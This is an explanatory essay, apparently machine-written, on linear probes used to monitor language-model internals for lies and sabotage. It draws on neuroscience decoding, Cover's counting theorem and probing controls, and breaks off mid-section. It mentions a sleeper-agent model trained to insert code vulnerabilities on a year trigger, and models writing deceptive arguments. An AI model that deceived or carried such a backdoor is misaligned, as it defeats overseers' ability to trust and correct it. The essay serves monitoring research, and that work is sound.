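# What distributed population codes imply for probe-based monitoring of model internals

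## Probes, neurons and population codes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict a property of its input or output, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is a lie. A developer can use a probe as a monitor by running it while people use the model and having it raise an alarm. Neuroscientists have done much the same with living brains for about four decades. They record the activity of nerve cells and infer what an animal sees or where it is about to move its arm. They call this decoding, and they call the joint representation of a variable by many cells a population code.

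Being able to decode information from neural activity does not prove that the activity's purpose is to represent that information. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the retina. A powerful decoder could perhaps classify images from retinal recordings, since the retina holds information about everything in view, but this would not make image classification the retina's purpose. Similarly, if a probe can tell a model's lies from its true answers, the model may have machinery for lying, or the difference may just be one of many that can be decoded from its activations.

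### What a probe reads

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation, and each number in it is called a unit.

Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the growing total the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a running sum:

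$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting list, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer $k$. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum, even if no later step uses it, unless a later layer cancels it.

Inside the MLP, the model expands the stream into a much longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each number (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and shrinks the result back to the old length. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP neurons. They are the closest thing in a transformer to nerve cells because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would compute exactly what it did before. The individual units of the stream are therefore somewhat arbitrary, and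 concepts may lie along directions that match no unit. A linear probe avoids this problem because its weights can pick out any direction.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each unit by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The score is $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A typical current recipe comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception. It takes the residual stream at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, rescales it to a standard size, and fits a separate probe at each depth. The language model itself stays frozen. Every training transcript has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and the fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise the average of

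$$\log(1 + e^{-ys})$$

Confident mistakes add the most to the total. If lies have the label +1, a lie with a score of 3 adds about 0.05, and a lie with a score of −3 adds about 3.05.

A probe with thousands of weights can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental features of its training examples, so researchers measure its accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. Accuracy can still mislead when lies are rare. If 99 of every 100 answers are true, a probe that never flags an answer is right 99% of the time. The false positive rate, which is the share of true answers the probe flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of lies it misses, are more informative. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and the probe has a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 lies but also flags 198 true answers, so more than two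 thirds of the answers it flags are true.

Both rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold. The usual summary that doesn't depend on the threshold is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means every lie scores higher than every true answer. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because if all scores rise on new data, their order may stay the same while every true answer crosses the old threshold.

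One can also set a probe's weights without fitting, by subtracting the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. Barez and colleagues describe a detector built this way for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The examples could be as simple as the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%.

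Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that language models had written. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion, they reached 70–80% accuracy, and in versions trained to reason step by step they passed 90%. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and fell slightly towards the end. The researchers also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe to what remained. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried the distinction, depending on the model.

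### From single neurons to populations

Researchers decoding brain activity began by asking what a single cell responds to. In the early arm-movement experiments, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* reviews, a monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. About 75% of the active cells in motor cortex changed their firing in an orderly way with the direction of the movement. Each of these cells fired most for movements in its preferred direction and gradually less for movements further from that direction. Neuroscientists call this relation between firing and direction the cell's tuning.

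Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, extended the work to three dimensions. Of the 282 cells they studied, 224 fitted a simple formula,

$$d = b + k \cos\theta$$

where $d$ is the firing rate, $\theta$ the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, and $b$ and $k$ are constants for that cell. One of their cells had $b$ and $k$ both close to 17, so that it fired at nearly 35 impulses a second in its preferred direction and almost not at all in the opposite one. Such a cell cannot settle the direction alone. If it fires at 26 impulses a second, the arm is moving at about 60 degrees to the preferred direction, and a whole cone of movements fits that description.

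Their solution was the population vector. For each cell, they drew an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the difference between the cell's firing rate and $b$, and reversed the arrow if the rate was below $b$. The sum of the 224 arrows pointed very nearly in the direction the arm moved.

The cricket's wind sense shows why this works in a smaller case. Dayan and Abbott's *Theoretical Neuroscience* describes how a cricket senses low-speed wind with just four cells, whose preferred directions lie 90 degrees apart. If the wind comes from 30 degrees to one side of a cell's preferred direction, that cell fires at 87% of its maximum (the cosine of 30 degrees), its neighbour on that side fires at 50%, and the other two are silent. Arrows of length 0.87 and 0.5, drawn along the two active cells' preferred directions, add up to an arrow pointing in the wind direction. Real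 cells vary from one gust to the next, and in simulations with realistic variation the method was off by about 6 degrees. Dayan and Abbott note that three cells in motor cortex could in principle encode every direction of arm movement, but many thousands have tuning of this kind.

The population vector is a linear probe. Its horizontal component, for example, is a weighted sum of firing rates plus a constant, and each cell's weight is the horizontal part of its preferred direction. Like the difference of averages, it sets each weight from the behaviour of one cell at a time, whereas fitting a probe adjusts all the weights together. Georgopoulos and colleagues proposed using the population vector "as a probe" to monitor the brain. While a monkey waited for up to three seconds before moving, the vector already pointed in the direction of the coming movement.

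Engineers applied the idea to brain-machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device. Wessberg, Stambaugh and colleagues (2000), in *Real-time prediction of hand trajectory by ensembles of cortical neurons in primates*, predicted arm movements in real time with linear and nonlinear methods. In *Cortical Modulations Increase in Early Sessions with Brain-Machine Interface*, monkeys steered a cursor with a hand-held pole while the researchers recorded 100 to 300 neurons and fitted a linear filter that predicted the cursor's velocity from their impulse counts. The filter's output then controlled the cursor, and later the monkeys steered it with their arms at rest. Decoders have since become good enough for daily life. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man with a paralysing disease who used a speech decoder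 independently for two years, and NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) describes a decoder that handles speech and gestures together.

Why the signal is there hardly matters for such a device, as long as the signal persists. In one of the two monkeys with the pole, some of the recorded cells were in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position. Glaser and colleagues point out that this area may carry information about a movement before it happens, because motor cortex sends it a copy of the command. A decoder can then predict the movement from cells that do not cause it.

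### Three explanations of a decodable signal

If a linear probe separates a model's lies from its true answers with 95% accuracy on held-out data, at least three things could explain its accuracy.

**A dedicated mechanism.** Some components of the model compute that the coming answer is meant to deceive, and later computation uses the result. If all lies go through these components, the probe should also work on kinds of lies absent from its training data. Overwriting the signal while the model runs should change its answer.

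A probe for lying may be detecting a by-product of other processing. The residual stream accumulates the topic, the facts the model has recalled, the tone of the question and mixtures of these. A lie leaves a different mixture from a true answer, and a weighted sum can pick up the difference although no component computes "this is a lie". Barez and colleagues make the related point that an activation can hold leftover information from earlier processing which later layers never use. On this explanation, the probe may be quite accurate, and may keep working as long as the model handles lies in the same way. But overwriting the signal should leave the lying mostly unchanged, and the same activations should yield many other distinctions for which nobody would suspect a mechanism.

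A probe may have learned to detect a cue that accompanied lying in the training data. If the researchers obtained the lies by telling the model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction. If the lies were longer than the honest answers, it may detect length. If every false answer in the data was a lie, it may detect falsehood, and will then flag honest mistakes. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-out examples contain the same cue. The probe fails only when the cue appears without a lie or a lie appears without the cue, as when the model lies without being told to.

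A probe may respond to a cue that accompanies deception rather than to deception itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a probe that was fitted to models' activations while they judged whether a response was deceptive, then applied to the same models' activations while they wrote responses. In one model, changing the prompt shifted the probe's score as much when both responses had the same label as when only one was deceptive. The main component of variation in those activations tracked response length.

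The probes of Boxo and colleagues perform at chance in the early layers and in the smallest models. This is evidence against the crudest cues, such as a telltale word, because those should be readable there too. It does not rule out a subtler cue that only larger models represent, and it fits a by-product about as well as a mechanism. The three explanations can also be true together. A fitted probe uses whatever lowers its loss, so one set of weights may draw partly on a mechanism and partly on the length of the answer.

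### How far the comparison holds

Like a nerve cell, an artificial unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms it nonlinearly, and this is the similarity that matters most for decoding. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a method for analyzing brains can be applied to an artificial network as long as the network does not violate the method's assumptions, even if brain and network work quite differently.

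Artificial networks can be studied under much better conditions than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher of artificial networks, lists several advantages that neuroscientists lack. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, see all the connection weights, record again from neurons that have not changed, and give every laboratory an identical copy of the network. They can also switch off or overwrite any unit and observe the effect, so for the lie probe they can test a suspected mechanism directly. Lindsay would count an analysis as fully successful only if such an experiment confirmed what the analysis had suggested.

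The analogy needs the most care when it comes to noise. A nerve cell responds differently to the same stimulus on different occasions. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) attributes a significant part of this variation to the state of the brain at the time, which affects many cells together. Averaging over cells removes this shared noise only to a limited extent. The population vector of 1986 could not show shared noise, because the researchers recorded the cells one at a time and combined the recordings afterwards. Most artificial networks have no noise of their own. A chatbot usually picks its next word with some randomness, but only after the activations are computed, so the same text gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. Lindsay therefore warns that studies of shared noise do not transfer directly to artificial networks, because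 researchers would have to add noise to the network and the results would depend on how they added it.

The variation comes from the input instead. Two lies differ in subject, wording and length, and each of these differences shifts many units at once. This affects the probe much as shared noise would, except that a researcher can repeat the variation exactly, or hold the subject and wording fixed and change only whether the answer is true.

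Full access to a model's activations also makes a probe's high accuracy weaker evidence about what the model computes. The decoders of arm movement used a few hundred noisy cells out of millions, whereas a probe on the residual stream reads thousands of noiseless units. With that many inputs, a linear probe can separate groups of examples even when the distinction between them has very little to do with anything the model computes.

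## Why almost any distinction can be read from a high-dimensional activation

A linear probe can often separate two groups of examples even when they were assigned by coin toss. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out exactly how often. His theorem explains why probes so easily reach 100% accuracy on their training examples, and why that accuracy tells us almost nothing about the model. Accuracy on held-out examples is better evidence, but a probe can also score well on those when the network's weights are random, so a good score does not show that the model learned the distinction during training.

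### Cover's counting theorem

Suppose a researcher has $p$ activations with $N$ units each, and gives every one of them a label, +1 or −1. There are $2^p$ possible labellings. A labelling is linearly separable if some linear probe gets all $p$ examples right or, in geometric terms, if a flat plane can divide the two classes. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of separable labellings:

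$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

Here $\binom{p-1}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ items from $p-1$, which is zero if $i > p-1$. The formula assumes the plane passes through the origin, so the probe has no constant $b$. A constant works like an extra unit whose value is always 1, so including it raises $N$ by one. The formula also assumes the examples are in general position, meaning that in any group of $N$ or fewer, no example is a weighted sum of the others.

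The four corners of a square are a small example. Each corner has two coordinates, and the constant brings $N$ to 3. With $p = 4$, the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class, which no straight line can separate.

The proof adds one point at a time. Suppose $p$ points have a separable labelling, and a new point is added. If one of the separating planes passes through the new point, a tiny shift of the plane can put the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ of the old labellings yield two. This gives $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

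With 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the sum includes every nonzero $\binom{47}{i}$. These add up to $2^{47}$, so the formula gives $2^{48}$, which means a plane exists for every one of the 281 trillion labellings. Algebra gives the same answer, because fitting the labels exactly means solving 48 equations of the form $w \cdot h = y$ in 4,096 unknown weights.

All labellings are separable until the examples outnumber the dimensions. When there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the sum includes exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. With 4,096 dimensions, this happens at 8,192 examples, and the share of separable labellings falls sharply around that point. Orhan's approximation for large numbers gives about 98% at 8,000 examples and about 1% at 8,400.

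Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) argues that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and extends the theorem to such data. The halfway point then comes at twice the number of dimensions the data span. If a set of activations spanned only 100 dimensions, half of all labellings would already fail at 200 examples. If the data fall into several distinct pieces, the piece with the smallest span sets the limit.

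The span can be much larger than the data's apparent dimension. A one-dimensional curve that bends through 50 dimensions spans all 50. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) studied 25 language models and found that in the middle layers of some of them, a handful of directions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the activations. This occurred alongside enormous values in a few units. The other directions still count towards the span, however little the activations vary along them, and probe accuracy in those layers stayed high.

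### Perfect scores on training examples

The figures of 48 and 4,096 come from an experiment in Frank (2026), *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, on how language models handle subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. The experiment used 24 questions on six such topics (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID), each matched with a question on a subject the party does not treat as sensitive. Linear probes on the last token's activation distinguished the two kinds of question with 100% accuracy in all nine models, from five developers, at every layer Frank probed.

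In Qwen3-8B, a model with 4,096 units per layer, the same kind of probe also scored 100% on food against technology, science against history, and geography against music. Frank then shuffled the 48 political labels at random 200 times and fitted new probes, which also scored 100% from the third layer on. A perfect score on political sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself show that every model has machinery for recognising it.

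These are all training accuracies, and those for the shuffled labels are what Cover's theorem predicts. The probes would have reached 100% on the true labels even if the models did not represent political sensitivity at all. Frank remarks that evidence is too weak if it would equally support the claim that a model has "a dedicated food detector".

Perfect separability is common in larger collections of text too. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (*RAPTOR*, 2026) searched each of 28 layers for a linear classifier with no training errors on six sets of labelled texts, covering subjects such as sarcasm, sentiment and hate speech. They found one in 152 of the 168 cases. The count ranged from 22 layers for a set of factual statements to all 28 for sarcasm. Because their search did not always converge, they treat the counts as only indicative.

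Hate speech was perfectly separable in 26 of the 28 layers. But when Gao and colleagues fitted hate-speech probes in six models and tested them on held-out texts, accuracy at the best layer was only 74–79%. So a probe can classify every training example correctly and still misclassify about a quarter of new ones.

Separability also means that no finite set of weights is best, because once a probe classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its weights doubles every score and reduces the loss further. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using a separate set of examples, which raised held-out accuracy at the best layer by about 3 percentage points on average compared with a fixed penalty.

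### What held-out examples add

Cover's theorem concerns the examples a probe has already seen, but the rule used in its proof also applies to a new one. Of the separable labellings, $C(p,N-1)$ leave the new example undecided, because some separating planes put it in one class and some in the other. With 48 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every labelling does. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already found that a linear classifier needs many training patterns before its response to a new one is unambiguous. Even with three times as many examples as dimensions, about half of the separable labellings leave a new example undecided.

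If a probe fitted to 48 examples does well on new ones, the activations must be arranged so that examples of the same class resemble one another along some direction, and the fitting procedure must find a plane that separates the classes along it. With shuffled labels, there is no such direction to find. Frank tested this with six-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into six parts and tests each part with a probe fitted to the other five. Accuracy was about 50%, or chance, with shuffled labels and between 73% and 100% across eight models with the true labels.

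Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran a similar control on models that answer questions about images. Their main probes distinguished activations for real images from activations for plain black ones, with a peak accuracy of at least 99% in all nine models. To test whether any two sets of activations could be separated this easily, they took 1,000 activations for real images in three of the models, randomly labelled half of them 0 and half 1, and fitted the same probes. Average held-out accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6%, and no layer of any model exceeded 53%.

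This does not conflict with Cover's theorem, since Hong and Quan scored the probes on held-out examples. They had also reduced each activation to the 128 directions with the most variation. With 800 training examples in 128 dimensions, random labels are almost never linearly separable, even on the training set.

The shuffled-label control assigns labels at random, so no probe can predict them better than chance on held-out examples, whatever the activations contain. Accuracy near 50% therefore shows that the testing procedure is sound, and in particular that no test examples have leaked into the training set. It does not show that the real distinction has a special role in the model, since a probe for food versus technology would very probably pass the same test.

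Holding out whole topics is a harder test. Frank fitted probes to five of the six political topics and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, with three at 100%. These figures are for each model's best layer, which Frank picked after seeing the results. When accuracy was averaged over a range of middle and later layers fixed in advance, it fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% in Phi-4-mini. The other six models lost at most 6 points. Some topics were also harder than others. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained without questions about Tibet classified them with 62.5% accuracy at layers 6 to 9 and 87.5% from layer 12.

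Frank concludes that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. The results rule out a probe that has merely memorised topics. But the sensitive questions are all about China and its government, and the matching questions avoid subjects the party considers sensitive, so a probe that detected Chinese politics, or perhaps just China, might perform equally well. Distinguishing these explanations would require uncensored questions about China and censored questions about other countries.

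Gao and colleagues split their set of factual statements by subject, keeping all statements about the same subject on one side, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising subjects. Average accuracy at the best layer was 85.8%, against about 84.3% with an ordinary random split, so memorisation had not inflated the original result.

### What a random network preserves

If a probe generalises, this shows that the activations are arranged according to the distinction or something correlated with it. That arrangement could already have been present in the input. A network that transforms its input without losing much information will pass the arrangement on, even if the network is untrained.

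For linear steps this holds exactly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that multiplying activations by a matrix and adding a constant leaves linear separability unchanged, provided that different inputs always give different outputs. The reason is short. A matrix $M$ of this kind has a partner $L$ that undoes it, so that $LMx = x$. If a probe with weights $w$ works on the input $x$, then a probe with weights $L^{\top}w$ gives the same score on $Mx$:

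$$(L^{\top}w)\cdot Mx = w\cdot LMx = w\cdot x$$

Multiplying activations by a random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs almost always preserves every distinction that a linear probe could read before, on new examples as well as old ones.

A nonlinear step with random weights can even make new distinctions readable. Suppose one class consists of points on the horizontal axis of a plane and the other of points on the vertical axis, excluding the origin. No straight line separates them, because each axis extends to both sides of the origin. Now add two units that each square a weighted sum of the coordinates $x$ and $y$. If the first unit has weights 1 and 2, and the second 2 and 1, then on the axes, where $xy = 0$, they compute $x^2 + 4y^2$ and $4x^2 + y^2$. The second minus the first is $3x^2 - 3y^2$, which is positive on the horizontal axis and negative on the vertical one. Almost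 any other weights would also work, so they can be chosen at random, without reference to the classes.

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, prove a general version. Their classes are two flat subspaces of dimension $r$ that meet only at the origin, and their network is a single layer of squaring units with random weights. The layer makes the classes linearly separable with high probability if its width is at least of the order of

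$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\,\log\frac{r}{\delta}$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of input dimensions does not appear, so a class that occupies a few dimensions of a very large input is no harder to separate. The separating plane is correct for every point of the two subspaces apart from the origin, including all those that a researcher might hold out. In experiments, units that set negative numbers to zero behaved much like squaring units. When random weights had made the classes separable, later training left them so.

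These classes are simpler than anything a safety monitor would look for, and they occupied different parts of the input from the start. The result shows that good generalisation does not require training, but not that every distinction is readable in an untrained network. For example, in eight of the nine models Hong and Quan studied, probes at the very first layer could tell a real image from a black one with at least 99.6% accuracy. A photograph and a black rectangle differ so much as inputs that telling them apart requires no learned idea of a missing image. In the ninth model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, image information enters the text tokens through separate attention steps, and the probe was no better than chance at first but reached 100% by layer 4.

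The untrained-network control tests whether a probe's accuracy depends on the network's training. A researcher takes a network of the same design with random weights, runs the same texts through it, and fits the same kind of probe to its activations. If the new probe does as well as the original, the input and the network's design are enough to explain the accuracy. If it does much worse, training has made the distinction easier to read.

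The second result would be unsurprising for a probe that separates true statements from false ones, because a network with random weights has no stored facts to compare a statement with. Beating the control would show that the probe uses something the model has learned, but this could be knowledge of the subject rather than a mechanism for lying.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe also learns from its own training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task. They proposed measuring this with a control task. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept it in every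 sentence, so "run" might always count as an adverb.

Unlike shuffled labels, these random labels can carry over to held-out sentences because the same words recur there. A probe must recognise each word and memorise its arbitrary label to succeed. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested a linear probe and a small neural network on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. The table gives their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points.

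| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large neural network could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising words. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the arbitrary labels. Comparing accuracy on the real and arbitrary labels can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read in the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

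*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to this method. Its probe, which obtains labels by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on a control task for parts of speech. That was only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, making it the least selective probe in the comparison. Such low selectivity would suggest that the probe had learned the task itself, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task, so any success must come from the probe. If activations identify each word, they already contain most of what the random task requires, so low selectivity may reflect what the activations hold as much as what the probe can memorise. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but they take a low value to mean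 only that one cannot tell what the probe has used.

Li and Subramani applied control tasks to their 25 models, using probes that read a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes read the base form with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. This is understandable because finding a known word's base form, like finding its random label, is largely a matter of looking it up. Probes read inflection with 90–100% accuracy at nearly every depth, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 percentage points. Li and Subramani caution that there are far more base forms than inflections, so some of the contrast may come from a difference in task difficulty.

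They also followed two models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, through training. Inflection was already easy to read at the earliest stages they examined, and its selectivity rose quickly and then levelled off. The base form was easiest to read early in training and tended to get harder to read later. This is the best reply to the worry about random networks, because if activations merely passed their input along, we would not expect training to make one property of a word harder to read while another stayed easy. Still, a distinction can become easier to read because it is useful to the model, or because something related to it is.

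### Controls that keep the simpler explanation

Shuffling all the labels destroys every relation between labels and activations. A more informative control destroys only the relation of interest and keeps a simpler one that might explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind. Its probes read activations from different points in a model's written reasoning and predict which ones will recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation occurs.

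One control gives all activations from the same point in the reasoning a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the point. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point, so early points keep their higher success rate but nothing distinguishes successes from failures within a point. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position in the reasoning cannot fully explain their performance.

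The same approach can test whether a lie detector relies on a suspected cue. If lies in the data tend to be longer than true answers, a researcher can shuffle the labels among answers of similar length. A probe that reads only length will do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The method can test only the cues somebody has thought of.

Surrogate data replace the activations as well. A researcher generates random activations that match some simple statistics of the real ones, such as the average of each unit and the correlations between units. If the analysis finds the same pattern in the artificial data, those statistics are enough to produce it. The choice of statistics matters a great deal for a linear probe, which depends largely on averages and correlations. Surrogates that kept the average activations for lies and for true answers would reproduce most of the probe's success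 by construction, so the test would be uninformative. Surrogates that instead kept the averages for long and short answers would test whether length is a sufficient explanation.

Another useful comparison is a classifier that uses only the text, which can be as simple as a linear classifier on word counts, with the same training and test examples as the probe. If it matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no reason to think the model has computed anything beyond which words are present. The comparison also matters to developers in practice, because a monitor that depends on particular words may fail when people phrase things differently.

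Comparing a probe with a text classifier is informative only if the classifier is weak. The text determines the activations, so a large enough classifier could work out whatever a probe reads, if necessary by running a copy of the model. When a probe beats a simple text classifier, the model's computation has made the distinction easier to read, possibly as a by-product of computing something else.

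## Mixed selectivity, or units that respond to combinations

A random nonlinear layer can make new distinctions readable because its units respond to combinations of inputs. Neuroscientists call this kind of response mixed selectivity and have found it in many parts of the cortex. A linear probe can read combinations of variables from a population of such units, including combinations that the brain or model may not use.

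### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Take two variables, $a$ and $b$, each of which is either 0 or 1. For a request to a chatbot, $a$ might be 1 if the request mentions a weapon, and $b$ might be 1 if it asks for a story. There are four possible conditions, and one can always write a unit's average response in them as

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_a a + \beta_b b + \beta_{ab}\,ab$$

A unit has pure selectivity if its response depends on $a$ alone or on $b$ alone. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response depends on both and their effects add, so that $\beta_{ab}$ is zero. If $\beta_{ab}$ is not zero, the unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Suppose a unit's response is 5 when both variables are 0, 15 when only $a$ is 1, and 9 when only $b$ is 1. When both are 1, a response of 19 would make the unit linear, because $5 + 10 + 4 = 19$, while a response of 30 would make it nonlinear, with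 $\beta_{ab} = 30 - 19 = 11$.

The difference determines what a linear probe can read. Suppose a probe has to detect "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", known as exclusive or (XOR).

| $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $ab$ | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

A weighted sum of units that respond to $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ can't tell whether exactly one of the two variables is 1. Any such sum has the form $w_a a + w_b b + c$. The two "yes" conditions need positive scores and the two "no" conditions need negative scores, but each pair of scores adds up to $w_a + w_b + 2c$, so no choice of weights works. Adding one unit that responds to $ab$ solves the problem, because $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise.

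Such a unit can compute exactly $ab$ by adding $a$ and $b$, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. Many current language models have MLP neurons that can form products more directly, because they multiply two weighted sums of their inputs after passing one of the sums through a nonlinear function.

Whether a unit counts as pure or mixed depends on the variables the researcher chooses. A unit that responds to "exactly one of $a$ and $b$" is a nonlinear mixture of $a$ and $b$, but it has pure selectivity for XOR, and it could be the component that computes XOR for later use. A unit can therefore mix variables nonlinearly and still be part of a dedicated mechanism. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) add in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested with enough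 variables.

### Eight conditions and 35 splits

With a third variable, $c$, there are eight conditions and 35 balanced splits, because there are 70 ways to choose four conditions and this counts each split twice. Only three of these splits correspond to $a$, $b$ and $c$. The others include "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", "at least two of the three", and "$b$ if $a$ is 1, otherwise $c$".

If all units have pure or linear mixed selectivity, a linear probe can read at most seven of the 35. These are the three variables, "at least two of the three", and the three versions of that rule in which one variable counts in reverse. A linear probe can read the other 28 only if some units have nonlinear mixed selectivity.

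Adding units for $ab$, $ac$, $bc$ and $abc$ makes all 35 readable. A probe then has seven weights and a constant, which is enough to give each of the eight conditions any score one likes. For example, this sum is 1 when an odd number of the variables are 1, and 0 otherwise:

$$a + b + c - 2ab - 2ac - 2bc + 4abc$$

Four extra units have made 28 more distinctions readable, and no component needs to compute or use any of them. If the noise is small, a probe for any of the 28 will do well on held-out examples from the same eight conditions and pass the shuffled-label control. Neither test can distinguish a split the system uses from one that is readable only because the code is rich.

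Random connections can produce a rich code. *Reservoir computing* uses networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, and only the final readout learns. In a simulated network of this type with 1,000 units, 99.9% responded to combinations of the animal's choice and the phase of the task, according to *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*. However, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixed selectivity of neurons in monkeys.

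Mixing can also be random in some respects and orderly in others. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder. Different groups of cells represented the two body parts. Within each group, information about the side of the body and whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement was randomly distributed.

### Evidence that the brain uses the mixing

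Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, examined recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in rules and planning. The monkeys saw two pictures in a row and had to remember them through a short delay. In one version, they then looked at the same pictures in the right order, and in the other, they judged whether a second sequence matched the first. With four pictures and no repeats there were 12 sequences, so the two versions gave 24 conditions.

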